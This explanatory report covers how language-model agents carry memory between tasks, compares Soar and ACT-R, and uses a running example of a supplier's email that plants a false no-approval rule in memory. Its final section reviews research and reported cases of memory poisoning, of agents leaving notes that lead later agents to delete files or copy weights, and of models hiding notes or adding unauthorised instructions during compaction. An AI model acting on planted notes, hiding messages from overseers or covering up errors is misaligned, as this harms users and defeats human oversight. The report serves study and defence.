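# Limiting and auditing what AI agents remember between tasks

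## What an agent keeps between tasks

A language-model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to choose actions as well as write answers. It may search a company's files, run code, send an email or pay a bill. Agent memory is whatever the system keeps from earlier work and can use again. Memory spares people from repeating their preferences, but it can also carry old mistakes, or falsehoods that somebody planted, into new work. Developers therefore want to control what passes from one task to the next and to check afterwards what did pass. Soar and ACT-R, two computer models of human thinking that are older than language models, keep the information they are currently using in a working memory, separate from their long-term stores. Designers of language-model agents can copy this separation, which may help with both control and checking,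 though the language model itself doesn't provide it.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Everything the model can take into account about the current task reaches it as input, mostly text, and the space for that input is called the context window. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions windows of 200,000 and one million tokens (word fragments) in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code.

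Ordinary software, called the harness, surrounds the model. It assembles the text for each call, sends it to the model, parses the reply and carries out any action requested in the reply. It does this through tools, such as a search function or a payment system. Stores are the files and databases that remain after the model stops running.

Without a harness and stores, the model starts every task afresh. Answering a request does not change the model's weights, and systems typically discard or reset the intermediate states of the computation when the request ends, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model also starts afresh with each message in a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full history with every request, and OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent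 and stateless. A chatbot that seems to remember the previous message has received the whole conversation again. Developers can insert replies the model never wrote into that history, and the model has no record of its own to compare them with.

Anthropic is testing an exception called "message threads", in which its servers keep the conversation, the developer sends only the new messages, and the model's weights do not change. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

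### How earlier work gets through

If an earlier task does affect a later one, then something outside the model carried the information, or somebody changed the model. The main routes are these:

- Memory files are notes that the harness copies into the context window. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh window and then, according to Anthropic, loads instructions that people write in files named CLAUDE.md, together with "auto memory", notes that the model writes about the user's corrections, preferences and ongoing work.
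- Databases hold larger collections, from which the harness fetches a few items at a time. The dominant design, in the account of Huang and colleagues, is a vector index, which converts each item into a list of numbers and returns the items whose numbers lie closest to those of the query.
- Shared documents and code carry information without anyone calling them memory. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* describes a design in which one agent prepares the ground for a coding agent that works through many separate sessions. The preparation leaves behind a feature list, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository (a project folder with its history of changes), as AI Engineer (2026) records in its summary of a conference talk.
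- Updated weights carry information when a developer trains the model further on records of its earlier work.

No single setting blocks every way an agent carries information between tasks. If a Claude Code user turns off auto memory, the next session still loads CLAUDE.md and can open every file that the previous session edited.

### The supplier's email

Suppose that a company uses an agent as an accounts assistant, and an employee asks it to enter a supplier's invoice. The harness puts the company's instructions, the invoice and the supplier's covering email into the context window. One sentence in the email suggests that invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval. The assistant enters the invoice and, before the task ends, writes a note for its memory file: "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval." The harness saves the note and clears the context window, which removes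 the email from the model's input but leaves the email's claim in the memory file.

Weeks later, another employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice for 480 dollars. The harness searches the store for entries about invoices, finds the note and copies it into the new context window, next to the company's own instructions. The model's weights haven't changed since March, but its input now contains one extra sentence, so it may pay the bill without asking for a second approval. That sentence was a supplier's suggestion that nobody at the company adopted, but it now reads like a company rule.

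### Definitions and hard cases

A task is one assignment with its own goal and end. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) call this an "episodic task", even if it runs for many hours, as long as it has one objective. They contrast episodic tasks with the "long-lived setting", meaning the users, documents, decisions and procedures whose effects outlast any single task. One message can involve both. For example, a user might ask for a report, which is a task with an end, and also ask that future reports use the same format, which changes later tasks. Users often want earlier tasks to influence later ones.

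Working memory is the information an agent can use directly during the current task. For a language model, this is mainly the text in its context window. A long-term store is anything written during one task and readable in a later one. Carry-over is the influence of earlier tasks on behaviour in a later task, by any route. A store does not guarantee carry-over. For example, a stored note about approvals has no effect if the harness never retrieves it.

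The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) gives a notation that makes this more exact. Without its indices for time and for multiple agents, an agent's choice is a = π(o, m, Q), where Q is the task specification, o is what the agent currently observes, m is what the system has retrieved from memory, and π is the policy that turns these into an action a. For the 480-dollar invoice, Q is the request to pay, o is the invoice and m is the note. Information has carried over through memory if emptying m would change a. This test misses information carried over through a shared document or further training, because the first arrives in o and the second is in π, and both remain when m is empty.

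A task is defined by its goal, so a product's "session" may contain several tasks or only part of one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a log outside the harness records every event of a session. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. The goal has not changed, so this is still one task, and the log has carried nothing over from another. But if the accounts employee reopens Monday's session on Friday with a different invoice, the software does exactly what it did after the crash, and Monday's email carries over into the context window of a new task.

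A codebase that the agent wrote last week is harder to classify. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) separates memory from environment by who controls the data. It treats the public Wikipedia as environment, because other users may change it unexpectedly, and an offline copy that only the agent may write to as memory. By that test, a codebase that other people also edit is environment. But the test is wrong for studying carry-over, because a comment that the agent left in the code last week can steer its work this week, whoever else has access. The definition above therefore counts the codebase as a long-term store. This makes the category very broad, since almost any file an agent leaves behind qualifies. With a narrower definition, however, a developer could lock the official memory and overlook the comment.

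A context window long enough to hold many tasks can be both working memory and a long-term store. Sumers and colleagues imagine a future model that keeps its entire long-term memory in a very long context. If the harness never clears the window, Monday's email is still there on Thursday, and the model can use it directly even though it dates from an earlier task. Hu and colleagues regard this as the general situation. In their view, one container can serve both roles without separate modules, and short-term and long-term effects come from when a system writes and reads. That seems right as a description of existing agents, but designers can still separate the two. A harness that empties the window after each task and saves only chosen entries has a distinct saving step, which an ever-growing window lacks, and other software can use that step to refuse an entry or record where it came from.

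### Working memory and three long-term memories

Sumers and colleagues' CoALA scheme adapts Soar's memory types to language models. Its working memory, which is somewhat broader than the context window, is a data structure that persists between model calls and holds the agent's goals, recent observations and intermediate results. For each call, the harness builds the prompt from part of this memory, then parses the model's output and stores the result there.

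Long-term memory has three parts. Episodic memory records what happened, such as sequences of events. Semantic memory holds knowledge about the world and the agent itself. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, some implicit in the model's weights and some explicit in the agent's code. The supplier's email could end up in any of the three.

| Memory | What it holds | What the email could become |
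|---|---|---|
| Working | Material for the current task | The email's full text, beside the invoice |
| Episodic | Events | "In March a supplier's email suggested that invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval" |
| Semantic | Facts | "Invoices under 500 dollars need no second approval" |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things | A line in the payment script that skips the second approval below 500 dollars |

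Information moves between these memories through three internal actions. Retrieval reads from a long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning reads from working memory and writes its results back there, as when the model summarises what it has just seen. Learning writes to a long-term memory. A fourth kind of action, called grounding, deals with the outside world, for example by paying an invoice. In each cycle the agent uses retrieval and reasoning to weigh candidate actions, then executes a learning or grounding action. Saving a note is therefore a distinct action, just as sending a payment is, and a developer could log or forbid it. According to the paper, most agents of the time instead learned on a fixed schedule.

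Existing systems use different parts of the scheme. ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with actions, has no episodic or semantic memory, so it has nothing to retrieve and no way to learn. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a game, stores events in a list and retrieves them by recency, importance and relevance. It also derives general statements from them, such as "I like to ski now", and saves these as semantic memory. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves program code as a reusable skill once it has worked.

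For the accounts assistant, the risk depends on which memory it writes to. The episodic entry still identifies the supplier as the source, so a person or model reading it later has a reason to doubt it. The semantic entry no longer identifies the source. The line in the payment script is worse, because it takes effect without any model reading a note. Sumers and colleagues rate writing to procedural memory as significantly riskier than writing to the other two, since it can easily introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. They also suggest separate permissions for each store. Their hypothetical shop assistant may read and write its record of dealings with customers, but may only read the inventory and its own code. Under the same permissions, the accounts assistant could keep the email only as an episode, though it might still retrieve that episode and act on it.

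These divisions are a vocabulary for describing and designing agents. Sumers and colleagues did not test whether they make an agent safer or easier to inspect. Researchers also disagree about the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues keep the same four types and add a sensory memory for raw input, while Hu and colleagues find the split into short-term and long-term memory too coarse and sort memories by function.

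### Limiting and auditing

Developers who separate an agent's memories may want to limit them or to audit them, and a system can do one well and the other badly. Limiting reduces the amount or kind of information that earlier tasks can contribute to later ones. Auditing lets a person find out afterwards what carried over, where it came from and, ideally, what difference it made.

The session log in Anthropic's hosted service is append-only, so software can add events but cannot rewrite old ones. An investigator with such a log could trace the 480-dollar payment back to the supplier's email, but the log would not have prevented the payment. If an assistant instead erased everything after each task except one mark per supplier, "trusted" or "not trusted", its memory would be severely limited, but an investigator who saw "trusted" could not tell whether the mark came from a manager's decision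 or the supplier's own email.

Claude Code both limits memory and lets users audit it. Its auto memory keeps an index file, and each session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first. This cap limits only the text loaded at the start of a session, and the model can open more notes as needed. It would not have stopped the sentence about approvals, which is 50 characters long. The notes are plain text, labelled with their type and time of writing, and users can read, edit or delete them. Anthropic warns that the model treats these files as context and may not follow them strictly, so they show what the model received but not what it did with it. Claude Code also deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but not the memory files. If the accounts assistant worked the same way, the dated note might still be there when someone questioned the payment,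 but the conversation showing that it came from the supplier might already have been deleted.

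## Working memory and long-term memory in Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, which are software that provides an agent's memory systems and its methods for choosing actions and learning. Developers add the knowledge needed for a particular job. Soar dates from the early 1980s. Its developers mainly want to build general-purpose agents, while researchers use ACT-R mainly to model how people think, including how long they take. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) calls them the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures.

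Soar and ACT-R share the basic layout that Sumers and colleagues adapted for language agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes this layout module by module. Procedural memory contains if-then rules whose conditions test only the contents of working memory. Declarative memory contains facts and, in Soar, past experiences. A stored fact affects behaviour only after a retrieval copies it into working memory, where the rules can test it.

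### One cycle in ACT-R

Suppose someone rebuilt the accounts assistant in ACT-R and gave it the invoice for 480 dollars. Its working memory would be a fixed set of buffers, each holding at most one chunk, ACT-R's term for a small named record with labelled slots. The goal buffer might hold a chunk with the slots "task: pay invoice", "amount: 480" and "approval rule: unknown".

ACT-R compares the conditions of its rules with the contents of its buffers. Several rules may match, but only one can fire. The choice depends on how well each rule matches and on its utility, a number that rises or falls with the rewards that followed earlier uses. For example, the winning rule might be "if the goal is to pay an invoice and the approval rule is unknown, look for an approval rule". When it fires, it places a cue, which is a partial description of the needed chunk, in the retrieval buffer. Declarative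 memory finds the best match, and a copy of that chunk overwrites the cue.

On a later cycle, the retrieval buffer holds a limit of 500 and the goal buffer holds an amount of 480, so another rule issues the command to pay. Researchers who model human behaviour allow about 50 milliseconds for each rule. The retrieval takes extra time, which depends on the chunk's activation, a score for how recently and how often the agent has used it.

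Whenever ACT-R clears a buffer, it adds the buffer's chunk to declarative memory, its long-term store, without any decision by the agent. Each buffer holds only one chunk, so ACT-R models rely heavily on declarative memory for intermediate results, and half-finished work ends up there too. The small buffers therefore tend to increase what an agent carries over. Developers of real-world agents also add buffers to suit the task, so even the limit on working memory is partly their choice.

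### One cycle in Soar

Soar's working memory is a graph made of small elements, each of which links an object to a value, such as "invoice 17, amount, 480". It has buffers for exchanging information with perception, long-term memory and the motor system (the part that carries out actions). Most elements can sit outside the buffers, however, and nothing caps their number. One decision cycle has five phases:

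1. Input: new data enter the buffers, including the invoice and anything that long-term memory has returned since the last cycle.
2. Elaboration: every matching rule of the following kinds fires, in parallel. Some rules draw conclusions ("this amount is below the limit"). Others propose operators, which are Soar's units of action ("pay now", "request second approval"), or express preferences among them.
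3. Selection: once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator.
4. Application: rules for the chosen operator change working memory. They may write a payment command into the motor buffer, or a cue into the buffer for semantic memory.
5. Output: Soar passes the commands and cues to the right modules, and the next cycle begins.

Soar keeps a conclusion from the elaboration phase only while the rule that produced it still matches. If an employee corrects the amount to 4,800 dollars, the rule that concluded "below the limit" stops matching, and Soar removes the conclusion and any proposal based on it. Soar does not remove an operator's changes in this way, so if the assistant has already saved its conclusion to semantic memory, the saved copy stays there after the correction.

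A cue can use any part of a stored fact. In *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, Mohan, Mininger and colleagues (2025) built a Soar agent that controlled a robot arm and learned words from a human instructor. Its semantic memory linked the word "red" to r43, a symbol for a region of colour space, and the agent could use either one to find the other, whereas a rule runs only from its conditions to its actions. The agent also accepted whatever the instructor told it, so it would have learned that "red" referred to a shape if the instructor had wanted that.

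Soar writes to each of its long-term memories differently. At the end of every decision, it automatically adds a snapshot of working memory to episodic memory, storing only what has changed. An agent can later step forwards or backwards through these episodes to reconstruct what it did. Facts enter semantic memory only when the agent deliberately stores them. Soar adds rules to procedural memory through a learning process called chunking.

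Soar's designers keep long-term facts out of working memory because matching rules against it takes significantly more computation as it grows. They did not intend the separation as a safeguard, and a Soar agent could still read a supplier's entire correspondence into working memory and store all of it. The separation gives developers a place to set a limit, but they have to add the limit themselves.

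### Activation and forgetting

ACT-R does have a limit of sorts on what comes back from declarative memory. It depends on base-level activation, a score that represents how likely a chunk is to be useful again:

B = ln(Σ t_j^(−d))

Here t_j is the time since the j-th use of the chunk, and d is the decay rate, normally 0.5. At 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. If the agent used a chunk 1, 4 and 16 hours ago, the contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75, and ln 1.75 is about 0.56. If the agent used another chunk only once, 100 hours ago, the sum is 0.1, and ln 0.1 is about −2.30.

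The agent can retrieve only chunks that score above a set threshold, so it effectively forgets a chunk when its score falls below that threshold. With a threshold of −1, the agent can retrieve the first chunk but not the second. If the agent doesn't use the first chunk again, its score falls below −1 after about 60 more hours, whereas a chunk used only once falls below −1 in about 7.4 hours. The threshold depends on the unit of time. In seconds, every score would be about 4.1 lower, and the threshold would have to drop by the same amount. In a full model, base-level activation is only part of the score. Links from the current contents of working memory raise the score, a poor match with the cue lowers it, and random noise can raise or lower it.

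In his comparison, Laird notes that ACT-R's declarative memory has no explicit forgetting mechanism. A chunk whose activation is too low can't be retrieved, but it stays in the store, so a person inspecting the store could still find the chunk with an activation of −2.30. If the agent encountered the same fact again, the old chunk would gain a new use, and an hour later its activation would be about 0.09.

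This kind of forgetting might have been enough for the accounts assistant if it had not kept using its false rule about small invoices. A note written three weeks ago and never used again would score about −3.11, far below the threshold. If the assistant had also consulted the note once a day for the past fifteen days, the score would be about 0.30. Because activation measures use, the rule's score rises each time a small invoice arrives and the assistant applies it.

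The agent can't read or edit its activation scores. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the metadata that the architecture keeps about them, so the agent can raise a score only indirectly, for example by rehearsing a fact. Soar's metadata also link a retrieved item to its source in long-term memory and record which elements the agent used to derive another element. But Soar keeps no such record for information that arrives through perception. An auditor could trace the approval rule back to the moment when the email's sentence entered working memory, but would need an episodic snapshot that included the sender's name to trace it further.

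### How Soar turns a solution into a rule

In ACT-R, a "chunk" is a record in memory, while in Soar it is a rule that the system has learned.

Soar learns a rule after the agent gets stuck at what Soar's developers call an impasse. This happens when the agent's existing rules propose no operator, when they propose several without adequate grounds for choosing between them, or when the agent selects an operator it can't carry out immediately. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace within working memory where the agent can plan, reason or search its long-term memories without disrupting the main task. Anything the substate passes back to the main task is called a result. When the impasse ends, Soar removes everything else in the substate.

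Suppose "pay now" and "request second approval" are tied. In the substate, the assistant retrieves the supplier's note, works out that 480 is below 500 and creates a preference for paying now. Chunking traces this preference back to the rule that produced it and checks which elements that rule tested. Any element that belongs to the main task becomes a condition of the new rule. If an element existed only in the substate, Soar traces it back to the rule that created it and repeats the check until it has found all the conditions.

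*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) uses letters to illustrate how Soar learns a rule. The agent derived H and I from C, D, E and F, then derived J from H and I, so it learned the rule "if C, D, E and F, then J". It had also derived G from A and B, but the rule omits A and B because J did not depend on G.

When the next small invoice arrives, the learned rule can fire without an impasse or a search of semantic memory. This saves time, but it makes the agent's memory harder to correct, because deleting the supplier's note from semantic memory would not delete the rule.

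ACT-R also learns rules by combining two that fire in succession and removing the retrieval between them. But the new rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R must learn it repeatedly before it replaces the original pair, whereas Soar needs to learn a rule only once.

### What goes wrong with learned rules

According to the *Procedural Knowledge Learning* chapter of the Soar manual, a learned rule is correct if it produces exactly the results the original reasoning would have produced. A rule is over-general if it can apply in situations where that reasoning would never have occurred.

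Soar can learn an overly general rule when chunking leaves out knowledge that the agent used. Chunking traditionally ignored the preferences an agent used to choose between operators, on the assumption that they made the search faster without affecting whether the answer was right. That assumption fails for some agents. For example, a developer may mark an operator as "worst" so that the agent uses it only after exhausting every alternative, but the learned rule omits the condition that the alternatives had run out. If the accounts assistant paid without a second approval only as a last resort, it could learn to do so straight away. Soar can now include these preferences when it traces a result, but that setting is off by default, as is rule learning itself.

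Missing information causes a similar problem. When the reasoning depended on something being absent from the substate, Soar leaves that condition out of the new rule because it can't determine why it was absent. An assistant that paid an invoice because it had found no objection might therefore learn a rule that pays invoices without checking for objections.

Older versions of Soar more often learned rules that were too specific. The rules kept the exact values from the original case, so a rule learned from a 480-dollar invoice might apply only to invoices for 480 dollars. Soar 9.6 works out which values can vary and within what limits, so it could learn a rule for any amount below 500. In the manual's comparison, an arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 and 8 in Soar 9.6. Eight rules are much easier for a person to check, but each applies to more cases, so a mistake in one does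 more damage.

Laird's introduction to Soar describes the new rules as correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. A rule that perfectly reproduced that reasoning would still count as correct if the reasoning relied on the supplier's false note.

Learned rules can also make an agent slower. Minton described this as the utility problem in 1988. According to the summary in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, using learned knowledge can take more work than it saves. Tambe and colleagues measured the effect of learning in Soar on eight tasks. In the table, an overall speed-up below 1 means that Soar spent more time matching rules after learning.

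| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Overall speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53 times | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.21 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 times | 0.85 |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.59 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 times | 10.27 |
| Monkey and Bananas | 4 | 6.20 times | 5.16 |
| Waterjug | 11 | 9.13 times | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09 times | 5.04 |

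Learning greatly reduced the number of actions in every task, but it also increased the time per action. In Magic-square, each action took about 25 times as long, so five learned rules made the task four times slower. The delay came from checking whether the rules applied. A condition such as "point x connects to point y" may match many pairs of points, and each further condition can multiply the combinations Soar has to try. In the worst case, matching is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

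These slow rules were rare. Among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, Tambe and colleagues found only these four that slowed down, and the Eight-puzzle barely did. Still, developers could not guarantee the agent's speed while such rules were possible. The researchers proposed restricting the language in which developers describe tasks, so that the time needed to check a learned rule would grow only linearly. Developers would lose some freedom in how they represented a problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a later version of Soar in which using a rule provably takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces.

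Another remedy is to delete learned rules. In the 1990 version of Soar, chunking could only add them. Kennedy and De Jong (2003) collected data on Soar's long-term learning and reported an effective approach to the utility problem. One method from this line of research removes a learned rule once it has gone unused for longer than a set time.

Derbinsky and Laird used base-level activation to decide what to forget in both working memory and procedural memory. Their approach removes information that the agent has stopped using and can probably rebuild, such as a rule it could learn again. They tested it on a mobile robot and on an agent that played the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and reported that it helped the agents cope with growing memories without making them less competent. According to Laird's comparison, agents rarely use the working-memory version because their reasoning usually removes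 what they no longer need.

This kind of forgetting works well for saving time and space, but less well for limiting carry-over. If Soar forgets the rule about small invoices while the supplier's note is still in semantic memory, the assistant can learn the rule again. To remove the supplier's influence, someone would have to delete both the rule and the note.

### What a language agent can borrow

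Much of this could run as ordinary software in a harness around a language model. The harness could score notes by activation, keep those scores where the model can't change them, and link each retrieved note to its source. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten older architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. It found that language agents already had many of the individual mechanisms, which developers had often arrived at independently.

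No system in the review connected activation to both retrieval time and the choice of action, as ACT-R does, and none connected different types of impasse to separate substates and then turned the solutions into rules, as Soar does. Fan and Lan do not claim that adding these combinations would improve agents' performance, which they regard as a question for experiments.

Soar detects an impasse when its rules don't settle what to do next. The robot agent that Mohan and colleagues built used impasses to ask its instructor for help. A language model has no built-in equivalent and can produce a plausible next step whether or not it has good grounds for one. Developers who want it to stop and ask about an unfamiliar approval rule have to train it to do so or add a check to the harness.

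Soar's way of recording its reasoning also carries over only partly to language-model agents. A Soar agent can't inspect its own rules directly, but a person can print them and use commands in the Soar software to see how the agent derived each learned rule. This is possible because every rule specifies the elements it tests. A language model receives the whole context window, and its answer doesn't identify which sentences it depended on. The harness can record that the approval note was in the window when the assistant paid the invoice, but someone would have to run the task again without the note to find out whether it made a difference.

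Language model agents differ most from Soar and ACT-R in procedural memory. A language model's knowledge of how to do things is mostly in its weights, which nobody can print as a list of rules. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes this knowledge as implicit and difficult to inspect, modify or combine, and proposes moving some of it into a readable graph of goals and prerequisites. A language model built such a graph for the game Minecraft from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The harness can give the model the relevant part of the graph as advice, or reject any action that breaks the required order.

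With the stricter version, the accounts assistant's graph could make a second approval a prerequisite for every payment, and a note in its memory file could not override that. But Leung and colleagues point out that a language model prone to ordering errors is a risky source for a graph meant to correct them, so people should verify the graph before relying on it. The model's weights would still govern everything the graph leaves out.

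In *CogRec* (2025), a recommender system, Soar makes the decisions and consults a language model only when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule. A person can read that rule and trace it to the model's answer, but Soar's trace doesn't show why the model gave that answer.

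## How memories from earlier tasks change later behaviour

The supplier's note changes one decision about one invoice, but some researchers expect lasting memory to change what an agent is, in effect, trying to do. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that agents which keep learning after release will pick up beliefs and habits that nobody tested. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. Alignment is the fit between a system's goals and the goals people want it to have.) *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how a rare bad value could spread through a memory store until most copies of an agent act on it.

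Together, the two essays depend on four claims:

- Useful agents will have lasting memory.
- Stored beliefs can redirect an agent's behaviour while its weights stay the same.
- Some entries encourage later agents to keep them and pass them on.
- Tests before release do not cover the memory that accumulates afterwards.

### Why agents get lasting memory

Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but they would never learn to recognise the common errors in a data-entry job, so their supervisor would have to write longer and longer instructions. An agent that forgets a solution also has to repeat the computation next time, and may not find the solution again. According to the Redwood essay, agents will probably need to remember old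 discussions and large codebases that they built over a long period.

In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Developers decided what agents stored because the agents weren't competent enough to decide. Since then, Claude Code's auto memory has let the model write its own notes, and *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful memories, calls lasting memory a standard component of production agents. The benefits may be smaller than Herd expected. In a comment under his essay, the writer Gwern reported no clear big benefit from ChatGPT's access to earlier conversations. But the argument depends only on developers providing memory, which they now do.

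### How stored beliefs redirect behaviour

Herd argues that a new belief can change how an agent applies its values without changing the values themselves. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people will apply those values very differently if it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems and stores that conclusion. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, π is the same and m has changed. Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder reports belong in, has no such effect. But Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate the learning that shifts alignment from the learning that makes an agent useful. The note about small invoices, for example, looks like any other useful fact about the company.

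Herd had little evidence at the time. He mentioned conversations in which ChatGPT claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly because of its memory feature. He also mentioned long conversations between models that ended in radical statements. He called these signals noisy and had not examined them closely. He pointed out that researchers could test the idea immediately with simple agents in text-based environments.

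Later experiments support the claim better, at least for behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put personal preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience into agents' memories, then checked the settings the agents chose when using tools for tasks where those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates may be much lower. With the same fault, the accounts assistant might cut short a fraud check because a manager had mentioned hating delays.

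Stored text can have a harmful influence even when it looks harmless. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report that after a system condensed hostile text into summaries, standard detectors no longer rated it as toxic, but the hostile framing still influenced later output. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for a related problem, in which sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) persists in an agent's stored profiles and memories.

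It is less clear whether memories make a change in behaviour persist after its cause is removed. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let 50 memories build up, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers still differed from the original answers about as much as they had under the edit. But this result is tentative, because almost any change to a model's context can alter its wording considerably.

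All of this is evidence of changed behaviour, which does not establish that goals changed. An assistant that chooses a cheaper setting may be pursuing the same goal as before, but doing it badly.

### Entries that encourage their own retention

In ACT-R, a chunk's activation rises whenever the agent uses it, whatever the chunk contains. The Redwood essay describes a stronger effect, in which an entry's content gives agents a reason to preserve it. If a few copies of an agent come to care about the long-term future, they have a reason to leave notes that make later copies care too. Copies that care only about today's task have no such reason, so values that favour long-term influence would tend to spread through the store, even if they were rare at first.

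The essay's example is an agent that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it writes a striking note in memory that people can't read. Later copies read the note and adopt its motive, which strengthens until they try to take power over the company, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data for future models.

The essay calls this risk speculative. It reports no clear example and leaves open whether such values would spread through stored vectors, shared documents or further training. One objection on the essay's Alignment Forum page is that if harmful long-term values arise because they are simple and easy to find, training would probably have found them already. The objection adds that selection among text memories would probably be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, which trains a model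 by rewarding successful actions.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) have since deliberately produced parts of this process, using pairs of sessions in 20 scenarios. In the first session, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) made the agent misaligned, meaning it pursued a goal its operator and user had not requested and would not endorse. The agent could not act on the goal in that session, but it could write to memory. In the second session, a fresh agent with a neutral prompt received the memory, an unrelated task and the tools needed for the harmful action.

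In one scenario, the first agent thought a folder of documents was a security risk and that someone should delete it. It had no tool for deleting files, so it left a note. The second agent's task was to save changes to a code project. It read the note, found the folder and deleted it, which destroyed the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

Across ten models, the whole sequence succeeded in 58% of runs when the first prompt stated the harmful goal. It succeeded in 18% of runs when that prompt described only the agent's values and beliefs, with no instruction to pursue a harmful goal or to store anything. Under these prompts, the rates for individual models ranged from 4% to 62%. The sequence never succeeded when the first agent had a neutral prompt.

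The 18% figure is the closest support for the Redwood argument, because the agents worked out for themselves that memory could serve a value they couldn't yet act on. It also comes closest to evidence of a changed goal, since the second agent acted differently than it otherwise would have. But that agent may simply have followed a note it trusted, much as the accounts assistant does. The researchers also used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour. They claim only that the behaviour can happen and have not shown that values acquired in training would have the same effect.

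Some of the notes stayed effective for a long time. The researchers inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, and the agents in those sessions could add notes but not delete any. In eight of the test cases the memory grew substantially, and in five of those the original note still caused the harmful action at close to the maximum rate after 100 sessions. The other three notes, which had the most harmful goals, lost their effect. In one case, an agent in the eleventh session added a warning that the note was malicious. In another, an agent checked the note against its surroundings in the first session and flagged it as suspicious. The third note was gradually buried under 59 kilobytes of other text.

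A note could also pass from a weaker model to a stronger one. In a scenario about copying a model's weights to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the sequence in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when the smaller GPT-5 Mini had written it. The researchers tested defences only in runs where one model played both agents. In those runs, the defences made the harmful action less common but did not stop it.

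Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one experiment, an agent that held such an idea exchanged messages with a new agent. The harness then wiped the new agent's context, so the idea could survive only in that agent's files. If those files would probably lead the agent to spread the idea further, it exchanged messages with another new agent, for up to ten rounds. To find ideas that spread well, the researchers had a language model rewrite the most successful messages over several generations.

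Some ideas lasted all ten rounds, but often changed along the way. One began as a call for AI rights and ended as a general practice of treating the next mind as real. In some chains, the original ideology faded while the rate of spread held steady. This fits the Redwood essay's point about selection, since the part of a message that gets agents to copy it can outlast the rest. Other results make the danger look smaller, since harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

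Das and colleagues also collect unstaged cases from other reports. An early version of Claude hid notes for later copies of itself. When some OpenAI models condensed a long context to continue a task (a step called compaction), they added unauthorised instructions, a few of them about covering up errors. The UK AI Security Institute reported misaligned goals that persisted through compaction during a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, agents in separate OpenAI evaluation runs used an internal package registry as a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier notes.

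None of these cases, as Das and colleagues describe them, shows a rare value becoming common among agents that began without it, so none quite matches the Redwood prediction. Compaction continues the same task, so the goals in those summaries had not carried over to a new task. The message board carried information between runs, but it connected agents that were already working on cybersecurity evaluations.

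### What tests before release can miss

Before release, testers have to use an empty memory store or an invented one. The Redwood essay argues that even a very large invented store would be a poor substitute for a real one. A real store contains the entries that survive as agents repeatedly read old ones, act on them and write new ones. A test with a limited budget can't reproduce months of this process.

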